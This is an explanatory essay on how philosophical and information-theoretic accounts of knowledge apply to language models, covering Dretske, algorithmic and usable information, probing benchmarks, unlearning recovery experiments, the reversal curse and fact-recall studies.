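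The probabilities in the logic are about where the tower is, and someone outside the network has to supply them. They are different from the probabilities that the network computes for the next token. A network could give "Paris" a probability of 0.999 after training on copies of one unreliable page. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) makes a similar choice explicit by assigning its probabilities to an adversary who considers all the possible executions from a global perspective. For a language model, the analyst takes that outside position.

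### Dretske's case for probability 1

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that nothing less than certainty would do. In his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he defines the information that a signal carries. A signal $r$ carries the information that $\varphi$ to a receiver who already knows $k$ if

$$P(\varphi \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(\varphi \mid k) < 1$$

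On Dretske's definition, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol, given the reading, is 1. He defines perceptual knowledge as belief caused by such information. The definition of information applies directly to a model's weights, but whether they contain anything like a belief is a separate question.

The first condition is close to the external definition. If there are finitely many admitted histories and each has a nonzero probability, a fact has probability 1 given the weights exactly when it is true in every history that ends with those weights. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) translates Dretske's account into modal logic, the family of logics that includes S5. The second condition is new and addresses the stone example. If the real history is the only one admitted, every truth has probability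 1 before anyone looks at the stone, so the stone carries no information.

Dretske also requires the connection between signal and fact to be lawful, not coincidental. His thermometer carries information about the temperature of his own room, but not about his reader's room, even if both happen to be at 72 degrees. Text can also match the world by coincidence. If a novelist invents a café near the Eiffel Tower and a real one of that name happens to exist, a model trained on the novel has no information about the real café.

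He gives three arguments for setting the probability at 1. One is about conjunction. Suppose that 0.95 were enough for information. A model that stored two facts, each from three independent documents, would have the information that the first is true and the information that the second is true, but not the information that both are, because the probability of both is about 0.945. With 25 independent facts the problem is severe:

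$$0.972^{25} \approx 0.49$$

The model would have each of 25 pieces of information, although it is slightly more likely than not that at least one of them is false.

Another argument rests on what Dretske calls the xerox principle, that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Without this principle, he argues, information couldn't flow along a chain. The principle fails for any threshold below 1. If a guidebook is right with probability 0.91, and a web page reproduces it correctly with probability 0.91, the page may be right with a probability of about 0.83. With a threshold between those two values, information could pass along each link without reaching the end of the chain.

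Finally, he thinks any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red. The same is true at higher probabilities. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, the holder of a losing ticket doesn't know before the draw that it will lose, although the probability of losing is 0.999999. That is higher than the figure for eleven independent documents about the tower.

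In *Probability and information*, a reply to Dretske, Suppes accepts the arithmetic of the first two arguments but denies that it is a problem. People rightly doubt a conclusion more when it depends on more separate pieces of evidence, and anyone who relies on copies expects some errors. He thinks that requiring certainty makes Dretske's theory a theory of an idealised world. A Geiger counter always misses some particles and gives some false alarms, but it would be absurd to say that an experiment using one conveyed no information.

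Suppes seems right about information. A model that has stored the majority view of three documents has some information about where the tower is, and 0.972 is a sensible measure of how good that information is. His examples are weaker evidence that the model knows where the tower is. In Dretske's examples of balls and lottery tickets, people have excellent partial information and still lack knowledge. Dretske observes in *The Pragmatic Dimension of Knowledge* (1981) that knowing that something is so isn't a matter of degree. The probabilistic logic can accommodate both views because it has separate symbols for knowing a fact and for knowing that the fact is probable.

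### Relevant alternatives

Dretske's standard may be impossible to meet. A spring in the fuel gauge could break, or someone could have tampered with the needle, so the probability that there is petrol in the tank, given the gauge's reading, is never quite 1.

Dretske replies that measuring the flow of information requires treating some conditions, which he calls channel conditions, as fixed. An engineer assessing a gauge, for example, assumes that the spring keeps its stiffness and assigns a probability of 0 to the possibility that it doesn't. Philosophers call such possibilities irrelevant alternatives, and the signal has to rule out only the relevant ones. Dretske compares this with emptiness. A refrigerator full of air molecules can still be empty, because molecules don't count as things when someone is looking for food.

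On this view, the tourist who has flown home from Paris may know that the tower is still standing, if its sudden collapse isn't a relevant alternative. For a trained model, declaring an alternative irrelevant means removing a history from $H$. If we remove every history in which the majority of documents is wrong, the model with three documents knows where the tower is.

But the analyst can't exclude those histories merely because they are improbable. Dretske gives the example of someone who sees Jimmy come through the door but couldn't tell him from his twin, Johnny. Even though Johnny rarely comes home so early, the observer doesn't know that it is Jimmy as long as it could be Johnny. The possibility that two documents out of three are mistaken counts in the same way, because the process that generates the corpus normally produces errors of this kind. A conspiracy of every guidebook publisher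 in Europe is more like a voltmeter's spring suddenly losing its stiffness, a possibility the analyst can ignore.

If the tower is in Paris, the guidebooks haven't conspired to hide that it is in Lyon. Once the analyst has excluded such a conspiracy, the external definition implies that the weights know there isn't one, although nothing in the training checked for it. On Dretske's definition, the weights don't carry that information, because the probability that there is no conspiracy was already 1. His account therefore rejects the principle that whatever carries a piece of information also carries everything that follows from it. Philosophers dispute whether knowledge obeys this principle, and Stine (1976) gives a qualified defence of it against those who thought that relevant alternatives showed it to be false. For language models, Dretske's result looks preferable, because a model shouldn't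 be credited with knowing something that the analyst only assumed.

Dretske concedes that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in what counts as fixed. On the views that *Really Knowing* (1989) discusses, relevance depends on what the knower, or the person who attributes the knowledge, considers likely, possible or otherwise significant. Neither option works well for a language model. Asking what the model considers likely assumes that it considers things, which is part of the dispute. If the attributor decides, a company that ignores errors in the corpus could say its model knows something, and a critic who raises the possibility of a conspiracy could deny it, even if they agree about everything that happened in training.

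It is better to let anyone propose a list of histories but require evidence for it. Much of this evidence would concern how the text depends on the world. To find out whether people would have written "Lyon" if the tower had been there, an investigator could check whether documents about other landmarks changed when those landmarks moved. The investigator would also need to trace where documents came from, since pages that repeat an encyclopedia, or that an earlier model generated from the same pages, are not independent evidence.

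Checking a sample of the corpus against reliable records would give an estimated error rate for each kind of claim, but it could never show that the rate is zero. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen statements and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. An audit can therefore support a claim about how probable an error is, but strict knowledge also requires an argument that the process that produced the text rules the error out.

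The training procedure also needs examining. A network might have learned to answer "Paris" for any famous French landmark. It would then answer correctly about the Eiffel Tower, but it would have given the same answer if the tower had been in Lyon and every document had said so. Retraining a small network on altered text could reveal this by showing whether the answer changes with the text.

The analyst has strong grounds for excluding histories in which the corpus is the same but the Eiffel Tower is somewhere else, such as Lyon, because an enormous number of visitors, photographers and mapmakers would have had to make the same mistake independently. But if one web page gives the birthplace of a minor engineer who worked on the tower, and twenty others copy that page, the analyst has no grounds for excluding a mistake on the original page, and the model's information about the birthplace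 is only as reliable as that page.

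## Information a model holds and information it can use

A model can fail to know something even when all its training text is true. Under the external definition, a machine knows whatever its state guarantees, which can include facts it has no way of working out.

Suppose a computer stores the number 8,051, which is the product of the primes 83 and 97. The number has those factors in every global state in which the computer stores it, so under the external definition the computer knows the factors, even if it has no program for finding them. The same would be true if the two primes had 300 digits each, although no publicly known method could then find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, depends on this difficulty. Its users publish such a product, and anyone who could factor it could read their private messages. Under the external definition,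 everyone who has seen the published number knows its factors.

Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. Like the lamp in the earlier example, an agent counts as knowing every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows, however long the proof. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) gives examples of where this matters: security analysts need to reason about eavesdroppers who can't factor large numbers, and game theorists about players who can't compute their best strategy. The same problem arises with language models. If a model's weights guarantee the heights in metres of the Eiffel Tower and 200 other towers, they also guarantee the product of all 201 heights, a number with hundreds of digits that the model may well be unable to produce.

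### Awareness

One repair adds a condition to the external definition. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, describe a logic in which an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. They published the full version in 1988. If $A_i\varphi$ means that agent $i$ is aware of the sentence $\varphi$, and $K_i$ is external knowledge as before, then explicit knowledge $X_i$ is:

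$$X_i\varphi \iff K_i\varphi \land A_i\varphi$$

An agent can now know $\varphi$ and "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" without knowing $\psi$, because it may not be aware of $\psi$. For example, a child who has never heard of prime numbers doesn't explicitly know that 83 is prime, although this is true whatever the world is like.

The awareness model works well when someone lacks a concept, since she is then unaware of exactly the sentences that contain it. It works less well when someone understands the question but can't do the calculation. Halpern and Pucella discuss Alice, who wonders whether some large number is prime. If it is prime, it is prime in every possible world, so the model can represent her ignorance only by leaving the sentence off the list of things she is aware of. This doesn't capture that Alice thinks the number might not be prime. For such cases they prefer a model that also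 contains impossible worlds, where some false arithmetic statements are true. If Alice is unsure about $k$ numbers, she considers $2^k$ worlds, one for each combination of answers, and only one of them is possible.

For a language model, the main difficulty is that nobody has an independent list of the sentences it is aware of. An analyst could compile one by asking the model questions and noting which it gets right, but then calling the model "aware" of a sentence would only restate that it answered correctly, not explain why.

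### Knowledge that an algorithm can compute

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), include the agent's procedure in the definition. They divide its local state into data $\ell$ and an algorithm $\mathsf{A}$, which takes a sentence and the data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of a sentence if the algorithm returns "Yes":

$$X_i\varphi \iff \mathsf{A}(\varphi, \ell) = \text{"Yes"}$$

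Here "No" means that the agent doesn't know that $\varphi$ is true, which is different from knowing that it is false. The answer "?" means that the agent can't compute whether it knows.

The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state, and it isn't enough for a suitable one to exist. If one program always outputs "Yes" and another always outputs "No", one of them answers any given yes-or-no question correctly, but having both doesn't help an agent that can't tell which one to use.

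Suppose two people receive the same encrypted message and only one has the secret key. Both have external knowledge of what the message says, but only the person with the key has an algorithm that can recover it. The key could count as data or as part of the algorithm, and Halpern and colleagues leave that choice to the analyst. The same choice arises for a network's weights, which are numbers that a program reads but also determine what the program computes. The algorithm also depends on the software around the model. A program that prompts the model with "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris?" in English is a different algorithm from one that prompts it in Finnish, and with the same weights one could return "Yes" and the other "?".

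An algorithm can return "Yes" to a falsehood, so Halpern and colleagues point out that the definition so far describes belief. To get knowledge, they require the algorithm to be sound:

$$\mathsf{A}(\varphi, \ell) = \text{"Yes"} \Rightarrow K_i\varphi \qquad\qquad \mathsf{A}(\varphi, \ell) = \text{"No"} \Rightarrow \neg K_i\varphi$$

Soundness doesn't require sophistication, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound. It does rule out any chatbot that ever agrees to a falsehood. The requirement can be restricted to chosen sentences and data, so one could ask whether a model is sound about the locations of famous landmarks. The answer would still depend on which training histories the analyst admits, because soundness is defined in terms of external knowledge.

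The definition fits how engineers often use the word "know". A computer waiting for an acknowledgment may already have enough information to infer that its packet has arrived, for instance from a third computer's message that could only have been sent after it did. Most programs don't check for such clues, so they keep resending the packet until the acknowledgment comes. When engineers say the sender "knows" the packet has arrived, they usually mean that the program's own check for the acknowledgment has succeeded.

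### Usable information

Algorithmic knowledge is a matter of yes or no. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure instead how much a limited observer can get out of some data. Let $Y$ be the thing to predict, $X$ the data, and $\mathcal{V}$ a family of predictors that the observer is able to use. Each predictor $f$ gives a probability to every possible value of $Y$, and incurs the same logarithmic penalty as a language model in training. The lowest average penalty that the family can achieve with the data is:

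$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Writing $\varnothing$ for no data, usable information is the amount by which the data reduces the penalty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Usable information is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is never negative, because the family $\mathcal{V}$ must allow an observer to ignore the data. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information, Claude Shannon's standard measure, which puts no limit on computation.

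A small example shows how far the two can differ. A sender encrypts a secret bit $Y$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, by tossing a coin to choose a key $k$. If $k$ is 0 she leaves the bit alone, and if $k$ is 1 she flips it. A memory stores the encrypted bit $c$ and the key together:

| Encrypted bit $c$ | Key $k$ | Secret bit $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

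Without the memory, the best prediction gives each value of $Y$ a probability of one half, for a penalty of 1 bit. With the memory, an unrestricted predictor can check whether the two stored digits differ, which always reveals $Y$, for a penalty of 0. So the memory carries one bit of Shannon information about $Y$.

Suppose the family contains only predictors that multiply each stored digit by a fixed weight and add the results to a constant. They compute a score $s = a + bc + dk$ and give $Y = 1$ the probability $1/(1 + 2^{-s})$, so a positive score favours 1 and a negative score favours 0. In the four rows of the table, the score in favour of the right answer is $-a$, $a + d$, $a + b$ and $-(a + b + d)$. These add up to zero whatever the weights are. If $m$ is the score in favour of the right answer, the penalty is $\log_2(1 + 2^{-m})$. This curve bends upwards, so the average penalty can't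 be less than its value at the average score of zero, which is 1 bit. The usable information is therefore $1 - 1 = 0$. With the same memory, the usable information rises to 1 bit if the family also includes a predictor that checks whether the digits differ.

Xu and colleagues give an example with RSA, where a message encrypted with a known public key determines the original text but is practically useless to ordinary language-processing programs. Suppose someone encrypts a single bit this way, with random padding so that nobody can simply encrypt 0 and 1 and compare. Suppose also that the best feasible program guesses the bit correctly 50.1% of the time and can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones. It should give each guess a probability of 0.501, so the usable information is:

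$$1 - \big(-0.501\log_2 0.501 - 0.499\log_2 0.499\big) \approx 0.000003 \text{ bits}$$

The encrypted message still carries one full bit of Shannon information, and decrypting it would raise the usable information to one bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the theorem that processing data can't increase the information in it, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Similarly, according to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a network's internal representation may contain a lot of information about something in a form so complicated that a simple predictor can use very little of it.

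Usable information is an average over many cases, so a researcher would usually measure it over many landmarks and cities. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for a single case. Suppose a predictor gives "Paris" a probability of 1/8 when it isn't told the landmark, and 1/2 when the input names the Eiffel Tower. The penalty falls from 3 bits to 1, so the usable information in that case is 2 bits. The figure can be negative if the input misleads the predictor, as a landmark's name might if it contained the name of another city.

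### Resemblance and effects on action

In a series of posts on the accumulation of knowledge, Alex Flint (2021) tested three simple definitions of knowledge: mutual information, a resemblance like that between a map and its territory, and an effect on action. He argued that none is enough and gave a counterexample to each. Examples involving the Eiffel Tower raise similar problems.

Mutual information is too common to establish knowledge. The tower's shadow slightly cools the paving stones beneath it, so their temperature carries information about where the tower stands, but the stones don't know where it is. Resemblance is neither sufficient nor necessary for knowledge. A souvenir model looks more like the tower than any sentence does, yet it knows nothing, and a traveller can find the tower using coordinates that look nothing like it. Knowledge doesn't require action either, since a visitor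 who counts the tower's steps knows how many there are even if they never use or mention the number.

One response to the last example is to consider what the visitor would do if asked for the number. Defining knowledge by what a system would do is also more promising for language models, because a model doesn't lose its information about the tower when nobody is asking about it. But what a model would do can depend heavily on how someone asks.

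### Text that a model can recite but not answer from

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this by training small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. One described Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996, who worked at Meta Platforms. Because the people were invented, the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained about each one. When a model is trained on web pages, it is hard to rule out that the test question was in its training data.

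In the basic version, each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order. After many passes through the text, the models predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. The models answered almost perfectly about the people in the question training, but one model averaged 9.7% on the others, whose biographies it had also memorised. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, which had always come straight after the person's name. A model more than five times as large, which saw each biography 1,350 times, also failed on people outside the question training.

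The result changed greatly when the biographies varied:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about people outside the question training |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five, worded the same, sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, worded differently, sentences in different orders | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for where the models stored the facts, by training simple classifiers to read them from the activations. With single biographies, a classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until the text reached the word just before the employer's name, where it succeeded almost every time. With varied biographies, it succeeded almost every time as soon as the person's full name had appeared. So the model trained on single biographies had apparently linked the employer to the sentences before it instead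 of to the person, and a question containing only the name didn't supply those sentences.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning can't extract facts stored in this way. Their experiments support this for models that have to answer immediately. But a program could first have the model recite the whole biography, starting from the name, and then read the employer from the result. This should often work, since the model had memorised the text almost perfectly. Under the definition of algorithmic knowledge, whether the same weights have the fact may therefore depend on the program. Under the external definition it doesn't, because the information about Anya's employer is in the weights whichever program is used.

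These models were tiny by current standards, and the biographies were far more uniform than text on the web. Researchers still use the method because it separates recall from other abilities. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), for example, uses an adapted set of biographies in which no fact follows from another, so a model can't reach the right answer by reasoning.

The experiments suggest why models answer easily about the Eiffel Tower, whose location appears on the web in many different phrasings. The minor engineer's birthplace is harder because it appears on only one page and twenty exact copies, which lack the variety that made facts easier to extract. But when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, whom they called celebrities, answers about the others improved considerably too, so the engineer's own biography doesn't have to be varied. Including questions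 about half of the people in the original training also helped, raising accuracy on the rest to 86.6% even when each person had only one biography.

### Facts that return after unlearning

Developers sometimes want a model to lose information, such as how to make a biological weapon. They use methods called unlearning, which adjust the trained model's weights until it no longer answers questions on the subject. The information may then be gone, or it may only be harder to reach. In one case, researchers recovered supposedly unlearned information about Harry Potter partly by changing the format of the questions.

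Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in a way that closely matches the training histories discussed earlier. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the correct answer, or in 1949. Unlearning has removed the fact if the final weights would not have been predictably different had the answer been 1949. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ the weights afterwards, the mutual information between them must be zero:

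$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Nobody can rerun a large model's training in a world where a given fact was different, so Deeb and Roger tested indirectly whether information stays in a model's weights after unlearning. They chose facts that models can't infer from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts, 628 questions, and tested it on the remaining 157. Learning the dates of some events shouldn't teach a model the dates of others, so any improvement on the 157 questions should come from information that was still in the weights. Earlier researchers had often retrained models on the same information that unlearning was meant to remove, which makes it hard to tell whether a model recovered the information or learned it again.

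They ran this test mainly on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, using three unlearning methods. One method reverses ordinary training on the unwanted facts, another disrupts the model's activations when the subject comes up, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. They considered versions that reduced accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. For facts from the model's original training, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with all three unlearning methods.

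That figure somewhat overstates how much came back, because the questions were multiple choice. Suppose a model originally got 80% of four-option questions right. Recovering 88% of that means a score of about 70%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the model would have regained about 45 of the 55 points above chance, or 83%. This is still strong evidence that most of the information had stayed in the weights. A failed recovery would be weaker evidence that information was gone, since a different attack might succeed.

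The results also depend on how a model learned the facts. Deeb and Roger trained models on invented people's years of birth and then applied unlearning to those facts. Their results suggest that facts taught in additional training can be easier to remove than facts learned in the original training, so testing an unlearning method only on newly taught facts may make it look better than it is.

Whether the unlearned model still knows when the World Health Organization was founded depends on which notion of knowledge we use. The program that simply asks the model no longer gets the right answer, so with that program the model lacks algorithmic knowledge of the date. But the date is usable information for anyone who can briefly retrain the model on other dates. People often describe human memory in the second way. If someone can't recall a classmate's name until she sees the names of others in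 the class, we would usually say she still knew it. The second notion matters more for a developer who publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model.

The Eiffel Tower's location would be even harder to remove because it can be inferred from other facts. A model that had lost every sentence placing the tower in Paris could still have the information that the tower stands on the Champ de Mars and that the Champ de Mars is in Paris. Under the external definition, it would still know where the tower is, but to give the location when asked, it would have to combine the two facts. Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess from other information, which excludes cases like this.

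## What a model's answers show

People usually judge what a model knows by asking it questions, and the simplest kind is a sentence with a blank. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned facts from databases into sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". They called the collection LAMA and checked which word each model put in the blank. The large version of BERT, which Google had released the year before, did about as well as a database that software had built from text stating the relevant facts. Many researchers have since used this test as a working definition of knowledge, by which a model knows where the Eiffel Tower is if it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in ___" with "Paris".

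How much a right answer proves depends on how easily a model could have guessed it. Suppose that a model that has the fact says "Paris" 99% of the time, and a model that merely associates French-sounding landmarks with the capital says it 60% of the time. If we thought the two equally likely beforehand, the answer "Paris" makes the probability that the model has the fact:

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.60} \approx 0.62$$

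If the question is instead where an engineer was born, and the answer is a tiny village that a guesser would name once in a thousand tries, the same calculation gives 0.999. So asking where the Eiffel Tower is, the usual example of something a model knows, is a poor test because the answer is easy to guess.

Changing the sentence can expose a guess. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted negations into the LAMA sentences. They also put misleading words in front of sentences that BERT had completed correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". For the Eiffel Tower, the changed sentences would be "The Eiffel Tower is not in ___" and "Lyon? The Eiffel Tower is in ___". The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT's accuracy fell sharply after such changes, and cites evidence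 that BERT could guess answers from superficial cues in the wording. If a model fills the blank with "Paris" both with and without the negation, it has associated the tower with Paris, but its answer doesn't depend on what the sentence claims.

A single wrong answer is weak evidence too, because the researcher may have chosen a bad wording. For this reason, *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats a score on such tests as a lower bound, and reports that showing a model a few completed examples first drastically improved its performance. Paraphrasing a sentence can also change the answer, and translating it may too. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is ___" with "Berlin", but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with "Hamburg". Whether this model knows the capital of Germany depends on whether one successful wording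 is enough or every wording has to succeed.

### Five definitions and a platypus

Fierro and colleagues used five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to decide how much consistency knowledge requires. They attribute these definitions to Crispin Sartwell, Robert Nozick, Timothy Williamson, Linda Zagzebski and J. L. Austin. The table lists the definitions in that order, with what each would require of a language model.

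| Definition | The model knows that $p$ if |
|---|---|
| True belief | $p$ is true and the model believes it in a strict sense |
| Justified true belief | $p$ is true, the model believes it, and there is a rationale for it |
| Knowledge as basic | $p$ is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Intellectual virtue | $p$ is true, the model believes it, and only the aim of truth led it to do so |
| Predictive accuracy | the model probably has strict true belief in $p$ and in its relevant consequences |

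Ordinary belief here means high confidence in $p$ compared with the alternatives, so "Paris" has to be well ahead of "Lyon" and "Rome". Strict belief adds two conditions. Writing $Bp$ for ordinary belief and $B^+p$ for strict belief:

$$B^+p \iff Bp \,\land\, \forall q\,\big[(p \Rightarrow q) \rightarrow Bq\big] \,\land\, \neg\exists q\,\big[Bq \land (q \Rightarrow \neg p)\big]$$

The model must believe everything that follows from $p$, and must not believe anything that implies $p$ is false.

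The definition of knowledge as basic is the only one that doesn't mention truth. On its most extreme reading, a model knows whatever it outputs, even a falsehood such as "the capital of Germany is Hamburg". This is a loose rendering of Williamson's view, since he holds that only truths can be known. Fierro and colleagues recommend using the other definitions.

Fierro and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta. When asked directly, the model answered that platypuses are mammals. It also answered that they have fur, as mammals do. But it answered no to "Do mammals lay eggs?" and yes to "Do platypuses lay eggs?", which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. They conclude that Llama-3 lacks strict belief, and so doesn't know that platypuses are mammals on the first definition.

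The model meets two other definitions of knowledge. When Fierro and colleagues asked it to explain step by step, it listed the features of mammals, matched them to the platypus and noted the exceptions, which they accept as a justification. It also has predictive knowledge, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly every mammal and so will seldom lead to a wrong prediction. They didn't test for intellectual virtue because it is still unclear how to do so.

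The failure on strict belief is less clear than it looks, because "Mammals do not lay eggs" is what linguists call a generic sentence, and generics tolerate exceptions. Someone can say without contradiction that birds fly and that penguins are birds that don't. Llama-3's explanation that platypuses lay eggs instead of bearing live young "like most other mammals" suggests the tolerant reading. "Does any mammal lay eggs?" would have been a better question, because answering no would have contradicted the statement about platypuses on any reading.

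People would also fail the strict test, since nobody is logically omniscient. The demand for consistency is just as severe. The logician Gottlob Frege built his account of arithmetic on an axiom that leads to a contradiction, as Bertrand Russell pointed out to him in 1902. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that Paris is not in France. On the strict definition, then, Frege didn't know that Paris is in France, or any other fact, while he believed the axiom.

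Strict belief therefore can't be a requirement for knowledge in the ordinary sense, though it is still worth measuring. The definition based on predictive accuracy is more reasonable because it covers only relevant consequences and allows some errors. Fierro and colleagues suggest a threshold of 95% in their formal version. For the tower, the relevant consequences might include that a visitor will need euros and that the Louvre is a short journey away. Even a model that gets each consequence right 95% of the time would get 20 independent ones all right only about 36% of the time, so a tester should report the success rate and not fail a model for one error.

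Another way to test consistency is to see what a model gives up when the evidence conflicts. The philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web, with logic and general science near the centre and particular observations at the edge. When an observation surprises people, they usually revise something near the edge. Someone who hears that a friend saw the Eiffel Tower in Rome will suppose the friend saw a replica. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested models from the GPT-4 generation and earlier on 1,709 general facts, each paired with an apparent counterexample. The models mostly kept the general fact when they had to choose the best explanation of the counterexample, but often gave it up when they had to choose which statement to revise. Google's Flan-T5-XXL kept it 83% of the time in the first task and 7% in the second.

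On Quine's view, that drop looks like a lack of stable commitment to the facts, but some of it may come from the second task's confusing wording. To keep "the kidney is located in the abdomen", a model had to choose to revise "There is no misidentification or mistake in observation", which means working through a double negative. A consistency test can't easily separate the effect of the wording from a lack of stable commitment.

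### Facts learned in one direction

The best-known inconsistency of this kind concerns word order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave versions of GPT-3 additional training on invented facts. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that all kept the same order. The largest model did well when a question followed the order of training and failed almost completely when it didn't:

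| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For facts trained with the name first, Berglund and colleagues also found that, given the description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. This is more informative than the wrong answers alone, because a model could answer wrongly and still weakly associate the description with the right name. They tried larger models, more data and different training settings, and none of them helped.

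The effect was milder with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could identify the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is more tentative, since nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals.

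The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they didn't lack the logic to do it. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with controlled experiments that separate word order from meaning. It attributes the failures to the left-to-right order of training, and finds that training on facts in both orders makes forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. People also find it harder to recall memorised sequences backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in models.

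A fair test of reversal needs a true inverse of the original statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't always produce one. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" implies that Paris contains the Eiffel Tower, not that "Paris is in the Eiffel Tower". But a model could correctly answer "What is in Paris?" with "the Louvre", so the question has to describe only one thing, such as the iron tower that opened in Paris in 1889.

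By 2026 the effect was much smaller in the most capable models, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still found reverse accuracy near zero when they trained models on new facts by ordinary next-word prediction. Commercial models do better partly because their training text contains well-known facts in both orders.

### How often recent models recall a fact

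The WikiProfile benchmark measures how much of the problem is left. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) built it from 2,150 Wikipedia facts chosen to be hard to guess, and tested 13 models. They distinguish encoding a fact from knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it can supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. A model knows a fact if it can answer four questions about it without the passage. Two questions follow the order of the source and two reverse it, with different wording within each pair. The model answers each question eight times and must get more than half of the gradable answers right.

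GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11% to 12% when they could first write out intermediate steps ("thinking"). Most of the errors were therefore on facts the models could produce in the right context. Calderon and colleagues compare these facts to lost keys, and facts that a model hasn't encoded to empty shelves.

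Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. But of the facts it encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of those from popular pages and only 63.3% of those from the least popular. The direction of the question mattered less. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source and 74% when it reversed that order. Thinking narrowed that gap from 9 points to 2. These figures describe the models of late 2025, and the newest in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3, have since had successors.

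Paraphrasing caused problems for early models, but in 104 statistical tests it made no significant difference to the overall performance of recent ones. This is encouraging, but it concerns averages. A model could answer half the questions correctly in one wording and the other half in another, and its average would be the same for both. This is why it is useful that the benchmark requires a model to succeed on all four questions about the same fact.

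The models had no trouble with reversed questions in multiple-choice form, and nine of the thirteen did better on them than on direct ones. The results could come from a two-way link that the models fail to recall in one direction, as Calderon and colleagues infer, or from a one-way link combined with a search. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that has only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk may fail when asked which band played its first gig there, but if "Oasis" is one of four options, it can start from the name and use the link it has. Thinking could work in the same way, if the model lists bands from Manchester and checks each one.

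### Instrumental knowledge

If a model answers reliably across wordings and directions, one can credit it with a limited kind of knowledge. In *From task structures to world models* (2024), Yildirim and Paul credit language models with one such kind, instrumental knowledge, which the models gain by using next-word generation as an instrument. One way to make this notion precise is to keep the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but adapt belief and justification to language models.

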